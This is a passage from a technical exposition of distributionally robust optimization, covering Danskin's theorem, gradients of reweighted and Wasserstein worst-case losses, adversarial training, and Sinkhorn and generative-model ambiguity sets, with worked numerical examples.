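Let $\Phi(\theta,y)$ be the complete inner objective, including the penalty if there is one, and let

$$V(\theta)=\max_{y\in Y}\Phi(\theta,y)$$

be its highest value over the ambiguity set $Y$. The envelope theorem, also known as Danskin's theorem, gives the gradient of $V$. The lecture by Cevher (2023), *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, states these conditions:

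- The set $Y$ is compact, which for lists of weights means closed and bounded.
- $\Phi$ is continuous, and differentiable in $\theta$.
- The gradient $\nabla_\theta\Phi$ is continuous in $\theta$ and $y$ together.

$Y$ must also stay the same when $\theta$ changes. If $y^*$ is the only maximiser at $\theta$, then $V$ is differentiable there and

$$\nabla V(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta,y^*)$$

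The loss does not need to be convex in $\theta$, so the theorem covers neural networks with smooth activations. ReLU units and some other common components have kinks that violate the smoothness condition at some parameter values, but practitioners use the formula anyway.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the theorem with $V(\theta)=\max_a(\theta a-\tfrac12a^2)$. The maximiser is $a=\theta$, so $V=\tfrac12\theta^2$ and its slope is $\theta$. Differentiating $\theta a-\tfrac12a^2$ with respect to $\theta$ while holding $a$ fixed gives $a$, which equals $\theta$ at the maximiser.

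The proof is short when the maximiser is a differentiable function of $\theta$ with derivative $J(\theta)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla V=\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta,y^*)+J(\theta)^\top\nabla_y\Phi(\theta,y^*)$$

If the inner problem has no constraints, $\nabla_y\Phi$ is zero at the maximum, so the second (implicit) term vanishes. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) gives this argument for min-max problems. Weights on examples need one more step because they must sum to one. At the optimum, the derivative of $\Phi$ with respect to each positive weight equals the same multiplier $\mu$. The implicit term is then $\mu\sum_i dp_i/d\theta$, which is zero because the sum of the weights never changes.

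A second proof works even if the maximiser has kinks. Move from $\theta$ to $\theta+td$, where $d$ is a direction and $t$ a small positive number, and let $y_t$ be a maximiser at the new point. Since $V$ is at least as high as the value of any particular $y$,

$$\Phi(\theta+td,y^*)-\Phi(\theta,y^*)\ \le\ V(\theta+td)-V(\theta)\ \le\ \Phi(\theta+td,y_t)-\Phi(\theta,y_t)$$

Divide by $t$ and let it shrink to zero. Compactness and uniqueness force $y_t$ towards $y^*$, so both outer expressions tend to $\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta,y^*)\cdot d$.

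Chi-squared weights need this second proof because they have a kink where an example's weight reaches zero. In the running example, with losses 1, 2 and 4, the first weight reaches zero at $\lambda=2/3$. The weights have no derivative at the kink in general, but the robust loss still has a gradient. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes the same situation for a smoothed maximum called sparsemax.

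The KL and chi-squared penalties are strictly convex in the weights, so the penalised form always has a unique maximiser. The penalty doesn't contain $\theta$, and the gradient is

$$\nabla V(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^n p_i^*\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$$

*Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) uses this formula for the KL penalty. Suppose the model has one parameter, and the three losses have gradients −1, 0 and 1. At $\tau=1$ the weights are 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844, so the gradient is 0.802. As a check, if each loss is linear in the parameter, raising the parameter by 0.01 changes the losses to 0.99, 2 and 4.01 and raises the penalised value by 0.0080.

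### When several distributions tie

Without a penalty, the worst case in group DRO puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. If two groups tie, any mixture of them is also a worst case, and $V$ usually has a kink. The general form of Danskin's theorem gives its slope in each direction $d$:

$$V'(\theta;d)=\max_{y\in Y^*(\theta)}\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta,y)\cdot d$$

where $Y^*(\theta)$ is the set of all maximisers. If they all have the same gradient, $V$ is still differentiable, as *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) points out. Otherwise a set of subgradients replaces the gradient, namely every weighted average of the maximisers' gradients. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) proves this for objectives that are smooth but not convex.

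Using the gradient of only one maximiser can then increase the worst-group loss. Suppose two tied groups have loss gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A small step against the first gradient lowers the first group's loss but raises the second's. Weighting the gradients by 1/3 and 2/3 gives the average (0, 1), and a small step against it lowers both losses. This average is the shortest vector in the set of subgradients, so its negative is the direction of steepest descent.

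*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) overlooked this. In adversarial training, the inner problem alters each input to raise the loss, and the paper states that the negative gradient at any maximiser is a descent direction unless it is zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues published a counterexample and proposed a corrected direction in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). On the CIFAR10 image data set, their method gained robustness faster early in training and was more stable. The standard method still performed better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain. Cevher, a co-author, remarks in the lecture that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

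Ties are harder to dismiss in group DRO because they are common at the solution. Training lowers the worst group's loss until another group's loss is equally high. An entropy term removes the kink by making the maximiser unique. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses one with strength $1/\eta$. For $B$ groups, the smoothed objective is the KL-penalised value at $\tau=1/\eta$ plus the constant $(\log B)/\eta$, so its gradient is a weighted average of all the group gradients. The objective exceeds the highest group loss by at most $(\log B)/\eta$. For three groups with losses of 1, 2 and 4, its value is 4.170 at $\eta=1$, and at $\eta=10$ the excess over 4 is negligible.

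Other ambiguity sets have ties in narrower circumstances. CVaR has a tie when several examples share the cut-off loss and their weights can't all reach the cap. A divergence ball has a tie when all the losses are equal, since every distribution in the ball then gives the same expected loss.

### Leaving out the penalty

The theorem applies only if the outer problem minimises the whole inner objective. If training drops the KL penalty after computing the weights and minimises only $\sum_i p_i\ell_i$, the implicit term no longer vanishes.

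To find it, write $\bar g=\sum_j p_j\nabla\ell_j$ for the held-fixed gradient. Differentiating the exponential weights gives

$$\frac{dp_i}{d\theta}=\frac{p_i(\nabla\ell_i-\bar g)}{\tau}$$

Multiplying by $\ell_i$ and summing gives the covariance of loss and loss gradient under the worst-case weights, divided by $\tau$:

$$\nabla\sum_i p_i\ell_i=\bar g+\frac1\tau\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(\ell,\nabla\ell)$$

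In the example at $\tau=1$, the average of loss times gradient is 3.3332, the average loss is 3.6456 and the average gradient is 0.8018. The covariance is therefore 3.3332 − 3.6456 × 0.8018 = 0.410, and the full gradient is 0.8018 + 0.410 = 1.212. Raising the parameter by 0.01 increases the worst-case expected loss by 0.0121. In the penalised objective, the covariance term cancels because the penalty $\tau D$ also grows at a rate of 0.410.

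The size of the error depends on the temperature:

| Temperature $\tau$ | Held-fixed gradient | Extra term | Full gradient without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.099 | 1.076 |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.410 | 1.212 |
| 2 | 0.488 | 0.426 | 0.914 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.102 | 0.203 |

A more accurate inner solution doesn't help, since all these numbers were computed with the exact weights. Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020), in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, point out more generally that the gradient computed with the inner solution held fixed doesn't estimate the true gradient when the outer and inner objectives differ.

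The full gradient is correct for the unpenalised objective, but that objective is an odd one to minimise. Its gradient multiplies each example's gradient by

$$p_i\Big(1+\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell_p}{\tau}\Big)$$

where $\bar\ell_p$ is the worst-case expected loss. At $\tau=1$ the three multipliers are −0.069, −0.074 and 1.143. The negative ones reward the model for doing worse on easy examples. If the first loss rises from 1 to 1.1, the worst-case expected loss falls from 3.646 to 3.639, because the first example draws weight away from the third. The penalised objective never rewards a higher loss.

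This mistake is easy to make in code because, if a program computes the weights from the losses and multiplies the two, automatic differentiation includes the covariance term by default. Either marking the weights as constants or differentiating the formula $\tau\log(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau})$ directly gives the penalised gradient of 0.802.

### Why the constrained form has no extra term

In the constrained form, the worst-case weights maximise the expected loss itself, so the theorem applies without any penalty. For a KL ball, the cancellation comes from $\tau$, which must change with the losses to keep the divergence equal to the radius. Since the divergence stays constant as $\theta$ changes,

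$$\sum_i\log(np_i)\,\frac{dp_i}{d\theta}=0$$

For exponential weights, $\log(np_i)$ is $\ell_i/\tau$ plus a constant shared by all examples. The constant drops out because the weights always sum to one. This leaves $\sum_i\ell_i\,dp_i/d\theta=0$, so the implicit term is zero.

With a radius of 0.1, the gradient in the example is 0.355 when the worst case is held fixed. If a program finds $\tau\approx2.83$ by a search, freezes it, and then differentiates through the exponential weights, it will add a spurious 0.338 and nearly double the gradient.

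All this assumes that the ambiguity set doesn't depend on the parameters, as it would if, for example, the distance were computed from the internal features of the model being trained. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) shows how the formula fails when the set does depend on them, using the problem of maximising $-y^2+y+2x+2$ over $y\ge-x$. At $x=-1$ the maximiser is $y=1$ and the true slope of the maximum is 3, but holding $y$ fixed gives 2. A more general envelope theorem, due to Milgrom and Segal, adds the constraint's multiplier times the derivative of the constraint, which is 1 here and brings the slope to 3.

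### What this does to the cost

Standard robust training needs no second derivatives or matrix inversion. Once the weights are known, the gradient takes one backward pass through the weighted loss, as in ordinary training on the same examples. Even the covariance term would need only first derivatives, because it only changes the multiplier on each example's gradient. Ma and colleagues' complaint that hyper-gradients are computationally intensive therefore barely applies here.

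Yang, Zhou and Lu (2025) draw the same contrast in *Nested Stochastic Gradient Descent for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Their ambiguity set uses the Sinkhorn discrepancy, a transport distance with an added divergence term, and they solve a small inner problem for each sampled data point. Their method needs neither second derivatives nor a strongly convex inner objective, both of which an earlier method required because it treated such problems as general bilevel ones.

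### Errors from an inexact inner solution

When the inner solution is only approximate, the held-fixed gradient is approximate too. Ablin and colleagues bound its error by a constant times the distance between the approximate and exact inner solutions. For example weights the bound is easy to derive. If $\tilde p$ are the approximate weights and no example's gradient is longer than $G$, then

$$\Big\|\sum_i(\tilde p_i-p_i^*)\nabla\ell_i\Big\|\le G\sum_i|\tilde p_i-p_i^*|$$

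An algorithm may have access only to the gap $\delta$ between its inner objective and the maximum. For the KL penalty, $\delta$ equals $\tau$ times the KL divergence of $\tilde p$ from $p^*$, so Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on the difference between two distributions, limits the gradient error to $G\sqrt{2\delta/\tau}$. Because of the square root, the gradient error can be larger than the gap when the gap is small. With weights of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.83 in the example at $\tau=1$, the gap is about 0.001, the bound is 0.044 and the actual gradient error is 0.022.

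Yang and colleagues prove a bound that is easier to check, because it uses the slope of the inner objective. Their inner variable is a single number, like the multiplier $\mu$ that makes the weights sum to one, and the slope measures how far the sum is from one. Changing this number moves all the weights in the same direction, so their errors can't cancel in the sum. If the slope is at most $\varepsilon$, the gradient error is at most $G\varepsilon$. The same argument works for the chi-squared weights at $\lambda=1/2$, where the exact multiplier is 2.5. Using 2.47 instead gives weights that sum to 1.02, so the gradient error is at most $0.02G$, and in the example it is 0.01.

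Ablin and colleagues also show that including the derivative of the inner solution can help when that solution is inexact, even though the term is zero at the exact optimum. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the error of this implicit-gradient estimate is proportional to the square of the inner error. Computing the estimate requires solving a linear system with one equation per inner variable, so improving the inner solution instead may take less computation.

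These bounds hold only if the approximate solution is close to the true maximiser. That is a safe assumption when the inner problem is concave, as in reweighting, but not when an algorithm searches for the worst alteration of an image. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a substantially suboptimal solution can make the outer gradient misleading, and notes that practitioners generally stop the inner search early.

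### A robust optimum and a fixed reweighting

At a local minimum of the robust loss with a unique worst case $p^*$, the gradient formula gives $\sum_i p_i^*\nabla\ell_i=0$, so ordinary training with the weights fixed at $p^*$ has a stationary point at the same parameters. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove a version that also covers tied worst cases.

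The proof starts with a finite list of distributions, such as one for each group, and considers all weighted averages of the gradients of their expected losses. If zero is among these averages, the corresponding weights give the required mixture. If it isn't, a hyperplane separates the set of averages from zero, so moving in some direction would lower every expected loss, including the highest. This is impossible at a local minimum of the highest loss.

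For an infinite family of distributions, the argument needs tightness, meaning that a single bounded region must contain almost all the probability of every distribution in the family. Without it, the mixtures may keep spreading out and not converge to any distribution. Image distributions are tight because pixel values are bounded. The proof also requires the loss gradient to be bounded and to vary smoothly enough with the parameters.

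A small convex example shows the result in a favourable case. Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and two groups with losses $w^2$ and $(w-2)^2+1$. The larger of the two losses is minimised at $w=1.25$, where both equal 1.5625 and their gradients are 2.5 and −1.5. With weights of 0.375 and 0.625, the weighted gradients sum to zero, and ordinary training with those weights also ends at $w=1.25$. Equal weights lead to $w=1$, where the second loss is 2.

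Convexity alone doesn't guarantee that training with the right fixed weights recovers the robust solution. If the two losses are $2+w$ and $2-w$, the robust solution is $w=0$ and the right weights are equal. But the equally weighted loss is 2 for every $w$, so ordinary training need not end at $w=0$.

Non-convex losses cause a more serious failure, because the stationary point may be a maximum. Słowik and Bottou use the losses

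$$C_1(w)=\tanh(1+w)+\epsilon w^2,\qquad C_2(w)=\tanh(1-w)+\epsilon w^2$$

with a small positive $\epsilon$. The robust solution is $w=0$, where both losses are 0.76. Equal weights make this a stationary point, but it is a local maximum of the average loss, so gradient descent moves away from it. With $\epsilon=0.01$, descent ends near $w=2.8$ or $w=-2.8$, where one loss is about 1.1 and the other is negative. An algorithm that keeps raising the weight of the worse group can fail as well. It eventually erases the minimum it is sitting in and jumps to the other side, where the other group does badly.

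Słowik and Bottou expect this problem to be rare in large networks, where training tends to reach regions with little negative curvature, but they say a definitive statement needs more evidence. If a large network fits every group almost perfectly, the weights hardly matter, as in the unregularised experiments of Sagawa and colleagues.

Even when a suitable fixed weighting exists, finding it generally means solving the robust problem first. The weighting also depends on how the designer sets up that problem. If one group's photographs come from a poor camera, its loss may stay high with any model, and plain group DRO will accept higher losses on the other groups for tiny gains on that one. Słowik and Bottou suggest subtracting a calibration constant from each group's loss, such as the lowest loss a model can reach when trained for that group alone. Different constants lead to different solutions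 and weights, so no single rebalanced data set is right for every purpose.

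## Worst cases that move the data points

With a Wasserstein ambiguity set, the worst-case loss in the running example can exceed 4, the maximum under any reweighting. The observed losses alone no longer determine the worst case, so solving the inner problem requires searching the space of possible inputs for those that increase the loss most.

### The Wasserstein ball and its dual

Let $c(z,z')$ be the cost of moving one unit of probability from $z'$ to $z$. In symbols, the Wasserstein distance is

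$$W_c(Q,\hat P)=\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim\pi}\big[c(Z,Z')\big]$$

The transport plan $\pi$ ranges over the joint distributions with marginals $Q$ and $\hat P$. The ball of radius $\rho$ contains every $Q$ with $W_c(Q,\hat P)\le\rho$.

If the nominal distribution gives each of $n$ examples the weight $1/n$, a plan is a list of distributions $Q_1,\dots,Q_n$, where $Q_i$ describes where the mass of example $i$ ends up. The inner problem is then

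$$\max_{Q_1,\dots,Q_n}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[\ell(\theta,Z)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[c(Z,z_i)]\le\rho$$

The examples interact only through the shared budget $\rho$. A multiplier $\lambda$ replaces the budget with a price per unit of transport, and each example then has its own separate problem. The best $Q_i$ puts all its mass on the point with the highest loss after subtracting the transport cost. This gives the dual

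$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\lambda(\theta,z_i)\Big\},\qquad \phi_\lambda(\theta,z_i)=\max_z\big\{\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda c(z,z_i)\big\}$$

Every $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the worst case, because the transport penalty for any distribution inside the ball is at most $\lambda\rho$. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prove that the bound is exact at the best $\lambda$ when the loss and transport cost are continuous. The loss doesn't have to be concave in $z$, because the inner problem is linear in the distributions $Q_i$. The maximisation over infinitely many distributions therefore reduces to choosing $\lambda$ and running $n$ searches, one for each data point.

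For a linear model with squared error, the searches have a closed form. Suppose the losses 1, 2 and 4 are squared errors, so the residuals have sizes 1, 1.414 and 2. Let the cost be the squared distance between inputs, and keep the labels fixed. If the coefficient vector has length $b$, moving an input by a distance $t$ can increase a residual of size $r$ to $r+bt$. The search is

$$\max_{t\ge0}\big\{(r+bt)^2-\lambda t^2\big\}=\frac{\lambda r^2}{\lambda-b^2}\qquad\text{for }\lambda>b^2$$

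With a smaller $\lambda$ the loss grows at least as fast as the penalty and the value is infinite. Substituting this into the dual and minimising over $\lambda$ gives a worst-case loss of

$$\Big(\sqrt{\text{mean squared error}}+b\sqrt\rho\Big)^2$$

With $b=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the best multiplier is 5.83. The worst case makes each residual 21 per cent larger, which raises the losses to 1.457, 2.914 and 5.828 and their average from 2.333 to 3.399. At a radius above 0.223, the average exceeds 4, the largest of the original losses. At $\rho=0.1$, a model with the same residuals but half the coefficient length would have a worst-case average loss of 2.841, so robust training favours small coefficients.

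### Linear models: a norm penalty on the coefficients

Logistic regression gives an even simpler penalty. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let $\theta$ be the coefficient vector, so that the loss is $\log(1+e^{-y\theta^\top x})$. Measure the distance between inputs in the $q$-norm, without squaring it, and again forbid changes of label. By Hölder's inequality, moving an input by a distance $t$ lowers $y\theta^\top x$ by at most $t\|\theta\|_p$, where $1/p+1/q=1$, and some direction achieves this. With $m_i=y_i\theta^\top x_i$, the search for example $i$ becomes

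$$\max_{t\ge0}\big\{\log(1+e^{-m_i+t\|\theta\|_p})-\lambda t\big\}$$

The slope of $\log(1+e^u)$ lies between 0 and 1, so the loss rises by less than $\|\theta\|_p$ per unit of distance. If $\lambda\ge\|\theta\|_p$, moving never pays and the maximum is the original loss. If $\lambda<\|\theta\|_p$, the gain eventually outpaces the cost and the maximum is infinite. The dual therefore picks $\lambda=\|\theta\|_p$, and the robust loss is

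$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log(1+e^{-y_i\theta^\top x_i})+\rho\,\|\theta\|_p$$

If the logistic losses are 1, 2 and 4, the coefficient norm is 1 and the radius is 0.1, the robust loss is 2.433. This equals Ma and colleagues' upper bound, which is the average loss plus the radius times the Lipschitz constant.

No distribution in the ball reaches this value, but distributions can approach it by moving a tiny share of the mass very far, to where the logistic loss is almost linear and close to its steepest slope. If inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, the formula may overstate the worst case.

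The same argument works for the hinge loss of support vector machines. The distance determines the penalty. If each feature can move independently up to a common limit ($q=\infty$), the penalty is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, as in the lasso, while Euclidean distance gives their Euclidean norm. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that such equivalences may explain why regularisation works well in practice.

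Penalties of this kind pull all coefficients towards zero, which wastes information if a related model already exists. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, change the transport cost to avoid this. Suppose an earlier model, trained on a larger population, has coefficients $v$. Their strict version forbids any move that changes the earlier model's prediction, so an input can only move in directions orthogonal to $v$. In the derivation above, the largest change per unit of distance falls from $\|\theta\|_p$ to the distance between $\theta$ and the line through $v$, and the penalty becomes

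$$\rho\,\min_{\kappa}\|\theta-\kappa v\|_p$$

As the radius grows, the solution approaches the best multiple of the earlier model instead of zero. The factor $\kappa$ can be negative, which helps if the earlier model has the wrong sign. A softer version discourages changes in the earlier model's prediction without forbidding them. With several earlier models, the penalty measures the distance to the set of all their linear combinations. If these models span the whole coefficient space, no input can move and the method reduces to ordinary training.

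In simulations with 150 features and 20 training examples, the method classified up to 2 per cent more accurately than a competing transfer method. With more data, the two were about equally accurate. Both clearly outperformed Wasserstein training without the earlier model. The simulated old and new coefficients had correlations between 0.3 and 0.95, so the experiments don't show what happens if the earlier model is irrelevant.

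### Neural networks and adversarial training

These closed forms rely on knowing exactly how fast the loss can rise in each direction. A neural network's loss can rise, fall and rise again as its input moves, so gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, plot the loss of a three-layer network with a single input and find many local maxima between −5 and 5.

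Sinha and colleagues prove that the search is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units. Such a network is piecewise linear, with a different linear function for each pattern of active and inactive units, and the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the network's size. Unless P = NP, no efficient method works for all such networks, although particular networks may be easy.

Adversarial training has the same difficulty. It minimises

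$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|z-z_i\|\le\rho}\ell(\theta,z)$$

which Wang, Gao and Xie identify as robust training with the infinity-Wasserstein distance. This distance is the longest move in a transport plan instead of the average cost, after choosing the plan that makes the longest move as short as possible. Each example then has its own limit and there is no shared budget to divide, so the multiplier disappears but the $n$ searches remain.

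Sharing the budget across inputs raises the worst-case loss somewhat. In the least-squares example with $b=1$, limiting each input to a distance of $\sqrt{0.1}$ gives an average loss of 3.364. The ordinary ball with an average squared distance of 0.1 gives 3.399, because it allows the input with the largest residual to move further than the others.

### Gradient ascent with a large enough penalty

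Sinha and colleagues make the search tractable by fixing $\lambda$ instead of the radius. They choose $\lambda$ large enough for the transport cost to outweigh the curvature of the loss. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the data changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the cost is $\frac12\|z-z_i\|^2$. Then $\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda c(z,z_i)$ is strongly concave in $z$ whenever $\lambda>L$, so it has a single maximum and gradient ascent converges to it quickly.

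A ReLU network generally does not meet this condition, because its slope can jump upward at a kink and no finite quadratic penalty can cancel that jump. Sinha and colleagues therefore use ELU units, which are smooth.

The algorithm draws a training example, moves it uphill on the penalised loss, and takes an ordinary gradient step in the parameters at the resulting point. By the envelope theorem, this step can treat the moved point as fixed. For non-convex networks, the average squared gradient norm falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ training steps, as in ordinary training. Inexact ascent adds an error that more training steps don't remove, and the bound on this error grows as $\lambda$ approaches $L$.

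The dual formula also provides a certificate, meaning an upper bound on the worst-case loss of a trained model. For any radius and any $\lambda$, with high probability the worst case around the true data distribution is at most

$$\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\lambda(\theta,z_i)+\text{a sampling error}$$

The certificate requires a bounded loss and, more importantly, that each search reach the true maximum. In the least-squares example, ignoring sampling error, $\lambda=5.83$ gives the exact worst case of 3.399 at a radius of 0.1. At a radius of 0.2 it gives 3.982, slightly above the true 3.900. But if the ascent left every example where it started, the formula would return 2.916 at a radius of 0.1, which is below the true worst case and would make the model look safer than it is.

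In the experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the strong concavity condition held for 98 per cent of the training data, so the guarantee was nearly complete but not strict. Sampling error is another limitation. Sinha and colleagues say their theoretical bound on it may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit it when they plot the certificate.

Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods. All the methods classified at least 99 per cent of the unaltered test digits correctly. Against small perturbations, the new method matched or outperformed the other methods, but it did worse against large ones. Protection against large perturbations requires a small $\lambda$, but the search is then no longer concave, so the method becomes a heuristic too.

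### Smoothing the search with entropy

The Sinkhorn discrepancy adds an entropy term to the transport cost, so that concentrating an example's mass on a single point becomes infinitely expensive. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, uses the cost $\frac12\|z-z_i\|^2$. Writing $\sigma^2$ for the strength of the entropy term and $q$ for the density of the moved mass, the penalised problem for example $i$ is

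$$\max_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(\theta,Z)]-\lambda\Big(\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_q\|Z-z_i\|^2+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(Z)]\Big)\Big\}$$

Apart from a constant, the terms in the inner bracket equal $\sigma^2$ times the KL divergence of $q$ from a normal distribution centred on $z_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. This is the KL-penalised problem again, with the temperature $\tau=\lambda\sigma^2$ and a cloud of points around one example in place of the training set. The exponential-weights formula therefore applies, and the penalised value is

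$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda\sigma^2\log\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim N(z_i,\sigma^2I)}\Big[e^{\ell(\theta,Z)/(\lambda\sigma^2)}\Big]$$

The worst case is an average of $n$ densities, one for each example:

$$q_i^*(z)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta,z)-\frac\lambda2\|z-z_i\|^2}{\lambda\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The density is high at points that have high loss and lie close to the original example. If the loss has several peaks, the density covers all of them in proportion to their height and width, so there is no single peak to find. As $\sigma^2$ falls to zero, the density usually concentrates on the solution of the original search.

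With a linear loss, the smoothing may change little. Suppose the example with a loss of 4 has one feature, the loss rises by 1 per unit of that feature, and $\lambda=2$. The original search moves the point by 0.5 and returns $4+0.5-\frac22(0.5)^2=4.25$. The log-mean-exp formula also gives 4.25 for every $\sigma^2$, but its worst case is a normal distribution centred on the moved point.

Even with smoothing, the expectation for the squared error of a linear model is infinite if $\lambda$ is too small, just as the unsmoothed maximum is. For a neural network, the expectation has no closed form, so an algorithm has to estimate it from samples, and taking the logarithm of the sample average introduces bias.

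Wang, Gao and Xie apply the same idea to adversarial training. They replace the maximum over each ball with $\eta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\ell/\eta}]$, where the expectation is over points drawn uniformly from the ball and $\eta$ is the strength of the entropy term. This expression approaches the original maximum as $\eta$ falls to zero, but very small values of $\eta$ cause numerical errors. A quadratic penalty is more stable, though it needs a one-dimensional search for each example.

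Their analysis also extends the norm penalties of linear models to neural networks. When the radius is small and $\eta$ is much smaller, the smoothed objective is approximately the average loss plus the radius times the average norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. This gradient is a multiple of the coefficient vector in a linear model, but in a network it varies with the input and approximates the change in loss only for small moves.

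### Sampling from the worst case

Wang avoids the log-mean-exp estimate by drawing samples from the worst-case densities and training on them. The paper presents this as a bilevel problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mu_i^*}[\ell(\theta,Z)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mu_i^*=\arg\min_\mu D_{KL}(\mu\,\|\,q_i^*)$$

The lower-level solution is simply $q_i^*$. The KL form is useful because Langevin dynamics, a standard sampling method, gradually reduces this divergence. Each step moves a sampled point by

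$$z_{t+1}=z_t+\alpha\Big(\frac{\nabla_z\ell(\theta,z_t)}{\lambda}-(z_t-z_i)\Big)+\sqrt{2\alpha\sigma^2}\,\zeta_t$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\zeta_t$ is standard normal noise. The first term in the bracket pushes the point towards higher loss and the second pulls it back towards the original example. The noise lets it leave a local maximum. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, arrived at essentially the same sampler at about the same time. Both papers observe that without the noise it becomes the ascent step of Sinha and colleagues.

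The objective and the gradient in Wang's formulation don't match. The upper level contains only the expected loss and omits the Sinkhorn penalty, but the algorithm uses

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim q_i^*}[\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,Z)]$$

which is the gradient of the penalised value. The gradient of the upper level as written would also include the covariance of the loss and its gradient, divided by $\lambda\sigma^2$. For instance, take one example at $z_1=1$, the loss $\ell=\theta z$, and $\lambda=2$. At $\theta=1$ the worst-case mean of $z$ is 1.5, and this is the gradient that the algorithm uses. The penalised value $\theta+\theta^2/4$ has the same slope. The upper level as written is $\theta+\theta^2/2$, whose slope is 2. The algorithm is therefore right for the penalised Sinkhorn problem that the paper sets out to solve, but the bilevel problem isn't equivalent to it.

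Wang proposes two algorithms. The double-loop version runs the sampler almost to convergence before every parameter update. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ parameter updates to reach a stationary point with tolerance $\epsilon$, and each update takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ Langevin steps. This gives a bound on the order of $\epsilon^{-6}$ gradient computations in total, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 64.

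The single-loop version keeps sampled points for every training example. Each iteration moves the points of a small batch by one Langevin step, then updates the parameters with momentum. The paper's introduction gives a rate of $\epsilon^{-4}$ for this version, but its convergence theorem proves only $\epsilon^{-6}$ times the number of training examples divided by the batch size, and even that assumes infinitely many sampled points per example. Wang calls the proved rate "likely suboptimal", since $\epsilon^{-4}$ is the known lower bound for general non-convex stochastic problems. The single loop has no advantage in proved rate, though each of its iterations takes much less computation.

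Both results also require each worst-case density to satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, which guarantees a convergence rate for Langevin sampling. A bounded loss is enough, but the guarantee weakens exponentially as the range of the loss grows relative to the temperature, $\lambda\sigma^2$. In one of Wang's experiments, $\lambda=20$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$, so the temperature is 2, and a loss range of 4 shrinks the constant in the inequality by a factor of about 3,000. Entropy therefore replaces strong concavity with a weaker requirement, but sampling may still be slow when the loss has high, separate peaks.

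In the main experiment, Wang trained small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked the test images with perturbations of increasing size. The baseline was Wasserstein training without entropy, tuned to the same limit on the average perturbation. On MNIST, the Sinkhorn classifier made fewer errors at every attack strength. The best value of $\sigma^2$ was 0.1 against weak attacks and 1 against stronger ones.

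Results on CIFAR-10 were much more sensitive to $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2=0.01$ the method outperformed the baseline, but with $\sigma^2=1$ its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 10 per cent, which is chance level for ten classes, because the noise had destroyed the features the network needed to learn. The single-loop algorithm converged with finitely many sampled points, so the theory's infinite-sample assumption doesn't seem essential in practice.

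### Generative models as adversaries

A Wasserstein or Sinkhorn set limits how far data can move, but a nearby point can still be impossible. For example, a small change to a pedestrian's path may produce a movement that no person would make. One remedy is to use a generative model to produce the worst case, so that the inner problem searches over the model's parameters instead of individual data points.

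Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig proposed an early version, P-DRO, in 2021. It trains a neural generative model as the adversary inside a KL ambiguity set, using approximations to keep the problem tractable. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, object that the KL constraint still rules out data outside the nominal distribution. Their method, GAS-DRO, builds on diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. It caps the generator's reconstruction loss on the training data instead of a distance. This indirectly limits the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, which stays finite when the generator produces new kinds of data.

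The generator affects the expected loss through the samples it produces, so Wen and Yang train it with policy-gradient methods from reinforcement learning. A multiplier rises when the reconstruction loss exceeds its cap and falls otherwise. They then train the forecasting or classification model on data from the resulting generator.

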